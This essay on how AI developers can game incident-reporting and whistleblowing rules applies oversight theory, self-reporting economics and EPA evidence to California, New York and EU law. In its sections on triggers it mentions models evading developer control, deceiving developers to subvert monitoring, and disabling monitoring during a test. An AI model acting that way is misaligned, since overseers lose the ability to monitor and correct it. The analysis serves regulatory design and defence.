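# How overseen organisations can game incident reports and whistleblowing channels, and how to design against it

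## Complaint-driven oversight, routine inspection and who controls the signal

An incident report is what an organisation files with an authority after something goes wrong. A whistleblowing channel lets an employee tell an authority, or someone senior inside the organisation, about misconduct or danger. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have used both for decades, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have extended them to the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. An authority that depends on these channels waits for reports instead of looking for problems itself, so it has to judge whether it can trust the reports it receives and what it can conclude when it receives none.

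Political scientists first studied this problem in the US Congress's oversight of federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two basic arrangements. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer (the regulator, legislature or other body that acts on what it learns) routinely looks for violations on its own initiative. Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists the usual methods as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer acts when someone reports or complains. Its main work is to make complaints possible by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge an agency in court, and help in acting together.

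McCubbins and Schwartz were responding to scholars who saw Congress's sparse record of inspection as neglect. They argued that legislators want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame, and that relying on complaints serves both aims better than routine inspection. Interest groups do most of the monitoring, and legislators spend their time only on matters that some constituent cares about and will be grateful to them for addressing. According to the anonymous student notes in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, complaints also improve coverage, because routine inspection examines only a sample of what agencies do, and Congress often states its goals so vaguely that nobody can recognise a violation until an injured party complains. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that the prospect of a complaint is enough to deter some misbehaviour.

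The argument about cost applies easily to a safety regulator, but the argument about credit does not, because it assumes a constituent who has felt the harm. A regulator trying to prevent a rare disaster has no such constituent until the disaster happens.

Magazinnik also reports the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that McCubbins and Schwartz treated the overseen agency or company as something a well-chosen procedure keeps in line. Potter describes a relationship with more give and take, in which the overseer sets up a process and the agency responds to it, often with the advantage of moving first. Organisations can respond to reporting rules in the same way.

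### When an overseer can learn from an informant

The sociologist Max Weber feared that officials would escape control by keeping their knowledge secret from the legislature that had delegated power to them. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins narrowed this concern to whether a legislator who knows little can learn enough from people who know more. Both that paper and their *Learning from Oversight* (1994) aim to derive the conditions for successful delegation, which earlier writers had assumed. In their account, a legislator has three sources of information. She can monitor the agency herself, but this takes considerable effort and gives up much of the benefit of delegating. She can rely on the agency's own report, though the agency may not want to tell her what it knows. Or she can ask an informed third party, who may have reasons to mislead her. Since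 anyone who communicates can lie, whether she can trust what she is told depends on the motives of the person telling her.

The model is a game in which an agency has proposed a new policy, *o*, to replace the status quo, *sq*. Both are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome to be as close as possible to its own ideal point. The informant knows where *o* lies, but the overseer does not and may not know what the informant wants either. The informant tells the overseer either that *o* is better for the overseer than the status quo or that it is worse. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an informant caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. Finally, the overseer decides whether to pay for its own inspection, and accepts or rejects the proposal.

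A liar therefore expects a penalty of *t* × *v*. A lie can gain at most the distance between the proposal and the status quo, so no informant will lie about a proposal within *t* × *v* of the status quo. For example, if the penalty is worth 0.5 on the policy line and the verifier speaks one time in five, no one will lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the status quo. An overseer who hears "better" still cannot be sure that the message is true, but she can rule out that the proposal is slightly worse than the status quo. But a fixed expected penalty deters small lies first and leaves the large ones, where the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

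The expected penalty is one of four conditions under which Lupia and McCubbins find that an overseer can learn from an alarm:

- **A penalty for lying.** It need be neither large nor certain, but the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing one who is caught and the size of the punishment must multiply to more than zero. They single out the first factor as the hardest to secure.
- **A costly action that the overseer can see.** An agency that pays to make a proposal reveals that it expects a change big enough to be worth the expense.
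- **Similar preferences.** Someone who wants the same outcome as the overseer has little reason to mislead her. When she is certain that the informant wants the opposite outcome, the message carries no information for her, even if it happens to be true.
- **The possibility of verification.** This works twice over, since it sometimes delivers the truth directly and it makes lying less attractive beforehand.

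Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the overseer to learn from the alarm. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from it, and unless inspection is practical for her, she effectively gives away the power she delegates. Strengthening any one condition never reduces what she can learn.

Lupia and McCubbins draw practical advice from this. An overseer can pick informants who share her aims, although people are sometimes misled by those they trust. She can set informants with opposed interests against one another, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Or she can establish a professional checker; their example is the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

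Bawn, commenting on the model in the same journal issue, changed its assumptions about who wants what. People who raise alarms are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, and in regulation they usually hold more extreme positions than either Congress or the agency. Legislators tend to know those positions well but often do not know the present state of affairs. The overseer of an AI company is in much the same situation, because it knows the company's commercial interests but not what is happening inside the company's computer systems.

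The model applies only partly to incident reporting, for three reasons. In the model, the informant always knows the truth, so honest ignorance cannot arise. The informant must also send one of two messages, whereas people in a reporting system most often say nothing. Finally, the game is played once and leaves out timing, so nobody can gain by delaying a truthful report.

### The sentinel

In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) call the person who sounds the alarm a sentinel. They write about voters overseeing politicians through elections, but the term also fits anyone who can raise an alarm about an organisation, such as an employee, a customer, a rival, an outside evaluator or a watchdog group. A sentinel sees and reports at least one of three things: what the official did, what resulted, or the circumstances at the time.

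Cameron and Gordon sort sentinels by what they want. A neutral conduit has no stake in the result and reports everything it knows. They treat this as a benchmark that the press and scientific experts approach at their best. An interested party wants the same policy whatever the facts. In their example, civil engineers will always give the nation's bridges a failing grade, so the grade is almost uninformative, but their silence would be good news. A challenger gains from whatever hurts the incumbent, so it will publish any damaging fact and withhold any flattering one. A rival AI company resembles a challenger only loosely, because a scandal at one developer may lead to new rules for all of them.

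How much voters can believe a sentinel depends on its evidence. Hard information is evidence that the recipient can check with almost no effort, while cheap talk is backed only by the speaker's word. Cameron and Gordon conclude that a challenger with hard information can be very useful to voters, but that one without it can be accused of fabrication and is often ignored. They also cite work on sentinels whose interests are so extreme that they raise false alarms until nobody listens.

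In their formal model, the chance that evidence reaches the sentinel depends on which policy the official chose. An official who understands this can weaken a reporting channel by choosing the policy that leaves less evidence, without interfering with the person who would raise the alarm.

### Reports that the overseen party files about itself

In the 1984 account, outsiders such as citizens or trade associations complain about an agency, and the agency has no say in whether they do. Incident-reporting rules often rely on self-reports instead. The company that suffered or caused the incident detects it, decides whether it meets the legal definition, writes the account and sends it. Lupia and McCubbins counted an agency's own statements as fire-alarm oversight, alongside those of third parties, but replacing third-party reports with self-reports weakens two of their four conditions.

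The overseer can no longer rely on shared preferences, because a company that expects a fine, bad publicity or a delayed product does not want what the overseer wants. Costly action also loses much of its force as evidence. A citizen who spends money on a lawsuit shows that the grievance is real, but a company that spends money on a legally required filing shows only that it obeys the law. That leaves penalties and verification, and penalties depend on verification because nobody can punish an undiscovered omission.

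The direction of a reporter's bias also affects which reports are credible. The civil engineers complain too readily, so their silence is reassuring. A company reporting on itself tends to report too little, so its silence needs checking, as does its assurance that an event was minor. Its admission of a serious failure is credible, since it has little to gain by inventing one.

An overseer can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much reassurance to take from the absence of a report. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has had a serious incident in a given quarter, and no report comes. If the company would have reported such an incident nine times out of ten, the overseer should lower the estimate to about 4%. If it would have reported only three times out of ten, the estimate should fall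 only to about 23%. These figures are invented, but with any figures, the absence of a report should reassure an overseer only if they already have independent grounds for thinking that the company would have reported an incident.

### Gaming, concealment and failure to notice

Gaming here means using discretion over a channel to change what the overseer learns, or when, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. For example, a company might read the trigger (the legal or contractual definition of an event it must report) as narrowly as the words allow to avoid reporting an embarrassing event, or hold a finished report until the last permitted day so that a product launch comes first. Both may be lawful. Illegal concealment is the narrower case in which a company knows it has a duty to report and breaks it. An honest failure to notice involves no choice about the channel, because nobody in the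 company recognised the event for what it was.

Some reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and a company that spends less on monitoring discovers fewer incidents. Its staff may be sincere when they say they knew of none, but someone set the monitoring budget. You can't tell from the budget alone whether that person wanted to save money or to avoid finding out about incidents.

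Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable incidents. The first notices 90 and reports 40% of those. The second notices only 40 and reports 90% of those. The overseer receives 36 reports from each, so it cannot tell from the counts that the first company is withholding most of what it knows while the second is fairly candid about the little it sees. It also cannot work out what share of all incidents was reported, because it does not know that the true total was 100. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for events that happened but appear in no report.

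The evidence that would establish intent is in internal messages, early drafts, and logs of who knew what and when, and the overseen company holds nearly all of it. Intent therefore comes to light mainly when an insider talks, an investigator compels disclosure, or an outside record contradicts the company's account. Without such evidence, a gap in the rules shows only that the company could have withheld something.

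In the theoretical model of *Regulatory quality under imperfect oversight*, agencies have no incentive to conceal their activities from the overseer, but they put too much into the kind of effort the overseer can observe. Forcing them to disclose more does little good, but improving the overseer's expertise or making disclosure less burdensome helps more. This result probably depends partly on the setting, since an agency asking for approval gains by showing its work, and a company reporting its own failure usually does not. Still, a developer can shape an overseer's view by showing a lot of safety activity as well as by leaving things out. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar danger in elections. When voters can see what a politician does but not the results, the politician may choose a popular measure while knowing it is useless.

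### The channels in three AI laws

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a January 2026 guide from the evaluation organisation METR, describes who must comply with the main laws. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, those that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and adds stricter duties for those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a short list of severe events, to the California Office of Emergency Services. The larger developers must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and give staff who work on risk an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk from retaliation if they go to the state Attorney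 General or a federal authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster incident reports and more detailed safety frameworks. The EU AI Act's safety requirements apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has not. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, which also takes whistleblower reports through an online tool.

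The incident channels in California and under the EU Code therefore rely on self-reporting. The employee channels rely on sentinels whose pay and careers depend on the overseen party. Signatories of the EU Code must also tell the businesses and users who rely on their models how to report incidents. This lets outsiders report, but they see only the model as they use it and not what happens inside the company.

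A brief web search found nobody who explicitly applies the 1984 terms "fire alarm" and "police patrol" to AI developers, but the same choice appears under other names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, proposed a policy of "trust but verify". It recommended systems for reporting adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, it concluded that regulators should use an industry's expertise while keeping independent means of checking its claims. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the report proposed both collecting alarms and raising the probability of verification.

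Others lean towards routine inspection. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours public supervisors with strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it, an approach that *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also examines. ARI, an American advocacy group, imagines government examiners working inside a fictional developer called Unicorn. The company formally notifies the government 45 days before it plans to start using a new model internally, but the examiners have known about the model for months, so Unicorn no longer controls when the government finds out.

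## When it pays an overseen party to report

A company that discovers a reportable incident can report it to the overseer or conceal it. Economists who study law enforcement model this choice as a comparison of costs. Let *r* be the cost of reporting, which includes any sanction, the delay to a product while officials ask questions, and closer scrutiny afterwards. Let *c* be the cost if the company conceals the incident and someone discovers it, which consists of the sanction for the incident, the penalty for hiding it, and any resulting lawsuits and loss of trust. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that someone will discover a concealed incident.

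Concealment then costs the company *p* × *c* on average, so a purely self-interested company reports when

*r* ≤ *p* × *c*

Dividing both sides by *c* gives *r*/*c*, the lowest chance of discovery at which reporting pays. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million and being caught concealing it would cost $60 million. The company reports only if *p* is at least 1/3. If it estimates *p* at 0.3, it expects concealment to cost $18 million on average, $2 million less than reporting, so it keeps quiet.

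An overseer can encourage a company to report incidents by reducing the downsides of reporting, by making the consequences worse if an unreported incident is discovered, or by making discovery more likely. California's SB 53 mainly uses the second approach, through a penalty.

### California's penalty for failing to report

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). In the example above, the maximum penalty raises *c* from $60 million to $61 million and lowers the threshold from 0.333 to 0.328. Only a company whose estimate of *p* fell between those two thresholds would change its decision.

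Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power involved. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the caps at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The table applies each maximum to the same example and, for SB 1047, assumes a model that took $500 million of computing power to train.

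| Penalty for concealment | Added to *c* ($ million) | Lowest *p* at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 |
| SB 53 as passed | 1 | 0.328 |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | 10 | 0.286 |
| SB 1047, first violation | 50 | 0.182 |

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. But much heavier fines would also push companies to file reports of little value.

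The law changes a company's calculation in ways beyond the fine. A legal duty to report makes silence a violation, which could make a later discovery more damaging in court and in the press. The duty also gives an employee who knows about the incident a definite violation to complain about. The California Legislature also lowered *r* by exempting incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a company can report without giving journalists the story. When *p* is 0.3, the maximum penalty adds $300,000 to the expected cost of concealment, so confidentiality encourages reporting more than the penalty does if it spares the company more than that amount in bad publicity.

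### Why a busy channel can miss serious events

Because the decision depends on the ratio of *r* to *c*, a company may report small matters and hide large ones. Suppose again that *p* is 0.3. A minor event would cost the company $1 million to report and $5 million if it were concealed and then discovered. Concealing it would cost $1.5 million on average, so the company reports it. A serious event would cost $40 million to report and $100 million if it were concealed and then discovered. Concealing it would cost $30 million on average, so the company hides it. A company with fifty of these minor events and two of these serious ones in a year would send the overseer fifty reports, none about the serious events.

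These figures are also invented, and with different ones the company would report the serious event instead. There is some reason to expect the pattern, though, because the cost of reporting can keep growing with the severity of the event, while a capped penalty cannot grow past its cap. A bad enough incident can stop a product launch altogether. But serious events are often harder to hide, because more people notice them. If the chance of discovery were 0.5 for the serious event, concealing it would cost $50 million on average and the company would report it.

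### A discount for those who report

The reporting inequality comes, in different notation, from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, people decide whether to do something that benefits them and harms others, and an authority inspects people at random and fines those it catches. Kaplow and Shavell then let anyone who admits the act pay a smaller, certain sum and avoid inspection. If the authority sets that sum at *p* × *c*, or slightly below, offenders have no reason to stay silent.

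This discount for reporting does not weaken deterrence, because it leaves the expected fine for the act unchanged. With a fine of $60 million and a 0.3 chance of inspection, an offender pays $18 million on average without the discount and $18 million for certain with it, so the same people find the act worthwhile in both cases. A larger discount would bring in reports just as well, but it would also lower the expected fine for the harmful act, to zero if reporting removed the fine entirely.

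The authority gains because it inspects fewer companies. Suppose 40 of 100 companies have committed a violation. Without the offer, the authority inspects 30 companies. With it, the 40 offenders come forward and the authority inspects 30% of the other 60, which is 18 companies. It can't stop inspecting those 60, because the risk of inspection makes the offenders come forward.

The discount has to be large when offenders are hard to catch. It must be 70% of the fine if the chance of discovery is 0.3, and 90% if it is 0.1. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too modest, even where punishment was far from certain. They also note that the analysis hardly changes if the harm is an accident that a company can make less likely by taking precautions, which is closer to an AI incident.

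Their result rests on several assumptions, and some of them fit AI developers poorly:

- **The authority sets the cost of reporting.** In the model *r* is a fine, so the authority can choose it. An AI company may worry more about delay and publicity. If these make up $15 million of the $20 million in the first example, the authority can waive only the remaining $5 million, and the company will still conceal the incident unless *p* is at least 0.25.
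- **Offenders know what they have done.** A company cannot disclose a violation that it has not noticed or does not recognise as one.
- **Reports are cheap to process.** Each admission saves the authority an inspection that it might have made, but costs it the handling of a case that it might never have found. Where handling is expensive and the harm small, as with minor traffic offences, a scheme may cost more than it saves.
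- **The authority examines people one at a time.** A police officer who watches a road sees every driver who passes, so one driver's confession saves the officer no work. Government examiners posted inside an AI company, as in ARI's fictional example, would be in a similar position.

Inspectors' errors weaken the argument for self-reporting less than one might expect. They make enforcement weaker with or without self-reporting, but the authority must then inspect more often to maintain deterrence, so each inspection avoided through an admission is worth more. The case for a discount is stronger when companies are cautious, because a cautious company prefers a certain payment to a gamble with the same average cost.

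Kaplow and Shavell also consider harmful acts of differing severity, which is relevant to a company that reports minor events and hides serious ones. The authority should inspect most often those who report nothing, somewhat less often those who admit something minor, and not at all those who admit the worst act. If *R* is the charge for admitting the worst act and *S* is the most the authority can make anyone pay, the probability of inspecting someone who admits an act with charge *r* should be (*R* − *r*)/(*S* − *r*). If *R* is $40 million and *S* is $100 million, the authority would inspect 40% of those who report nothing and 39.4% of those who admit an act with a charge of $1 million. Admitting something minor should barely reduce the chance of inspection, because someone hiding a serious act could easily do the same.

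### What companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. It introduced this Audit Policy because companies were afraid to look for violations that regulators or litigants might use against them. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) distinguish two decisions a company makes, whether to look for violations and whether to correct them. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out the first decision because everyone in it already knows what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making fines depend on how much the company investigated itself, so that investigating does not leave it worse off.

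The EPA divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" part takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the "gravity" part depends on how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the gravity part if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a recurrence. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts the gravity part by 75%. The company still owes the economic benefit part, so it does not profit from the violation. Neither reduction applies to repeated violations or to those that caused or may cause serious harm.

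The EPA cited the number of disclosures as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Using EPA records for 1994 to 1999, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations in 137 Audit Policy cases, about 3,400 in total, with those in more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those that the EPA uncovered. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and the rest were failures to prepare plans for diesel spills.

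A failure to report can be more serious than a slow leak, since firefighters may need to know what a building contains. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore used fines before any discount as a second measure of severity. The average was $5,674 per violation disclosed under the Audit Policy, $17,800 in cases the EPA handled internally and $527,236 in cases that went to court. The gap also appeared among violations of the same law. Under the main hazardous waste law, the average fine was $468 for disclosed violations and $20,537 in cases the EPA handled internally.

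The comparison has some weaknesses. Pfaff and Sanchirico used their own judgement to classify the disclosed violations, and many of these came from a few very large cases, although the result held when they counted only one violation per case. The EPA's own cases also depend on what its inspectors look for, so they are an imperfect guide to violations overall. The exclusion of serious harm must explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, since an average fine of $17,800 suggests that many of the violations in ordinary administrative cases were not grave either.

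The reporting inequality may explain the pattern. Under the policy, a company that discloses a violation pays only the economic benefit part of the fine, while one that conceals it and gets caught pays both parts. The ratio *r*/*c* is therefore the economic benefit as a share of the whole fine, whatever the fine's total size. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, so disclosure paid if the company thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. But if a company had saved $1.5 million by putting off buying pollution equipment, and the gravity part was $0.5 million, disclosure would pay only if the chance of discovery was at least 75%.

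This fits the few cases for which Pfaff and Sanchirico could separate the two parts of the fine. Besides GTE there were seven, and in five of them the economic benefit was 2% or less of the total fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test the explanation properly, and they offer other explanations that can't be ruled out from the same records. Paperwork failures may be easier to find. Disclosing illegal emissions may also expose a company to private lawsuits that disclosing a late form does not, which would raise *r* for the more serious violations.

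Their most troubling suggestion is that some companies disclosed minor violations to draw attention away from major ones. They found no direct evidence of this, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive. They proposed an experiment in which the EPA would convince companies in selected areas that disclosure had no effect on their chance of inspection. If companies had been disclosing minor violations as a distraction, they should then do so less often.

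### Whether inspection prompts disclosure

If companies weigh costs in this way, those that expect inspectors should disclose more. Short and Toffel tested this in *Turning Themselves In*, the working version of an article they published in 2008, using a large dataset on the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or an enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. They also found some evidence that disclosure increased where state law gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed, but no evidence of an effect where it only kept audit documents confidential. Both results fit the inequality, since immunity directly lowers the cost of reporting, while confidentiality for audit documents does little for a company that has decided to tell the regulator.

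*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations came to light in the same period.

The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Companies whose violations came to light without disclosure had probably faced more inspection than most, so comparing against them could hide an effect of inspection. Short and Toffel's result could instead overstate the effect, because inspectors tend to visit places where they expect trouble, and those facilities may have had more to disclose. On balance, the evidence favours some effect, because *Should you turn yourself in?*, a separate study of hazardous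 waste enforcement, also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. But none of these studies assigned inspections at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The hazardous waste study also found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) likewise found that regulators moved enforcement effort away from companies that disclosed. This gives a company a reason to disclose that is unrelated to the violation it discloses. In the earlier example, a company hides a serious event that would cost it $100 million if discovered. If disclosing a minor event lowers the chance that the serious one is discovered from 0.3 to 0.2, the disclosure costs the company $1 million and saves it $10 million on average.

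Whether regulators should relax in this way depends on who discloses. Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter enforcement. However, the working paper version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found this improvement only at facilities with clean past records, and the hazardous waste study found that facilities with poor records gained the larger reduction in inspections. If both findings are right, regulators reduced inspections most at the facilities that did not improve.

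### Duty, habit and reputation

Companies do not always calculate this way. Some report because the law requires it, because a compliance department does so routinely, or because managers want others to trust them. We can add these motives to the inequality as an amount *m* that the company would give up to report, so that it reports when *r* ≤ *p* × *c* + *m*. In the earlier example of a serious event, *m* would have to be at least $10 million for the company to report. A modest sense of duty will therefore change close decisions but not those where concealment saves a great deal.

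Adding *m* can also make the theory impossible to disprove, because a large enough *m* can explain any surprising report. Asking which reports each motive would produce is more useful. A company that disclosed out of duty would presumably disclose illegal emissions at least as readily as missing forms, so duty alone does not explain the reports the EPA received. Habit explains them better, because a compliance department that spends its time checking forms will mostly find problems with forms.

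The evidence for social pressure is better in financial reporting. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, of which 170 voluntarily restated their earnings to disclose past wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this in response to informal pressure from other firms in their industry, and less likely in response to formal regulatory sanctions. A simple reading of the inequality would predict that sanctions encourage disclosure. Perhaps companies that see regulators punish wrongdoing learn how much an admission could cost them. Sanctions can raise *r* as well as *c*, so they encourage disclosure only if they raise the expected cost of concealment by more than the cost of reporting.

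Motives also affect what happens after a company promises to police itself. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on later work by Short and Toffel, reports that regulators' attention does more than their threats to make companies keep such promises. Salzman, a law professor interviewed by the magazine, thought senior managers were more likely to support self-policing if they chose it freely, but added that large penalties do improve compliance. Short suggested that activists could also help by watching companies.

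Concern for reputation can also discourage reporting, because a company that wants to look safe has a reason to hide incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. If outsiders are likely to discover an incident, a company that wants to look honest may report it. An overseer usually can't tell from outside whether a company cares more about looking safe or looking honest, and the company's priority may change when new managers take over.

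## Defining the event that must be reported

A company compares the consequences of reporting and staying silent only once it accepts that an event is reportable. It is usually the first to judge whether an event meets the trigger for reporting, using facts that nobody outside the company knows. If it can place an event outside the trigger, it owes no report, faces no penalty for silence and can truthfully say that it complied with the law. The designer therefore first has to decide how to word the trigger, since companies can game the system from that point on.

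### California's critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident and requires frontier developers to report any event that fits one of them.

One kind of reportable incident involves a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Accessing, changing or removing the weights without authorisation counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hurts nobody is not reportable under this heading. If the stolen copy contributes to injuries a year later, the duty to report arises then, provided the developer learns of the injuries and connects them with the theft.

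Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Act does not define loss of control, so a developer can dispute both whether it lost control and whether that caused the death or injury.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is the third kind, and it has the most demanding definition. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

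- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

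It is unclear how much harm must occur before this duty applies. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack could have caused $5 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $200 million. Arguably, a catastrophic risk had begun to materialise. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the full figures as the requirement, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would do the same. The company might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. That argument is strongest for the most surprising incidents, which a regulator would most want to hear about.

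Only the fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible because developers run such evaluations to learn when models will deceive them, and a duty to report every deception they elicit would discourage the tests. But the exclusion does not cover evaluations designed for other purposes, such as a test of chemistry knowledge during which the model disables its monitoring.

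The Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and by then amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

### New York and the European Union

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, lists the same four kinds of incident almost word for word. Arnold and Llerena report that Illinois's SB 315 uses an identical definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendments also brought New York's law closer to California's in other ways, for example by adopting the same revenue threshold for large developers. New York's duty to report is slightly broader because it applies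 once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody in the company has formally decided that one has.

The EU starts from a list of harms. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
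- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Kodama and Chen explain that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights, to the events that must be reported. One death is enough to trigger the duty to report, and the words "or indirectly" make it harder for an organisation to escape that duty by pointing to an intervening cause.

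| | California and New York | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control kills one person | Reportable | Reportable |
| Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A model's autonomous cyberattack causes $100 million of damage and no injury | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable as serious harm to property |
| A model deceives its developer and does no harm | Reportable if outside a test designed to elicit it and the catastrophic-risk condition is met | No category for deception alone |
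| In force | California since January 2026; New York from 1 January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU trigger covers more events overall, but unlike the American definition, it does not include a model learning to hide its activity from its developer. That warning sign may matter a great deal before the model damages anything.

### Four ways to stay outside a trigger

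A company that wants to avoid reporting an event can classify it as a test, dispute the cause or severity of the harm, or split the event into several smaller ones. Any of these may also be an honest reading of the facts, so the evidence of gaming is usually in how the company reached that conclusion.

**Classifying the event as a test.** A developer constantly runs evaluations and writes the plans for them, so it could add a line about deception to every plan and then claim that any deception during testing was behaviour the test was designed to elicit. An overseer could look for identical wording in unrelated plans, or for edits made after the event. A designer could limit the exclusion for tests to behaviour that a dated plan named in advance and that stayed inside the test environment. If an agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself) reached an outside company's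 computers, the exclusion would then not apply, whatever the plan said.

**Disputing causation.** The American definitions depend on words such as "results in", "causing" and "materially contribute". When a model helps an attacker who also used ordinary hacking tools, the developer can say that the tools caused the harm. New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025) observe in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that this lets companies hedge their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled.

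That provision may encourage reporting, since a company can file without accepting blame. But a company could also deny blame earlier, to justify not filing at all. An overseer should be suspicious of a company that finds an outside cause for every harmful event but credits its own safeguards for every harmless one. Basing the duty to report on whether the model was involved, and leaving the question of cause to the investigation, removes most of this discretion.

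**Disputing severity.** The company often makes the first estimate of damage, and it can leave out lost business or the cost of rebuilding a system. If the threshold is a billion dollars, such omissions can easily keep all but the largest disasters below it. "Materially increased" risk is even harder to measure, because it requires a comparison with the risk before the event. Estimates that are repeatedly just below a threshold are a sign of gaming, as are estimates that drop after the legal department reviews them. A threshold is harder to game if it counts something others can check, such as the number of outside systems a model entered.

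**Splitting the event.** The $1 billion must come from a single incident. If one agent enters 40 companies' systems and does $30 million of damage in each, the total is $1.2 billion, but a developer that treats each intrusion as a separate incident has 40 events far below the threshold. Its records of them would probably share a model, a software flaw and a date. A rule could require companies to add together the damage from events that have the same cause and occur within, say, 30 days. It should also require them to list each event separately, or a company could hide a long series of failures in one report.

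### One event under three laws

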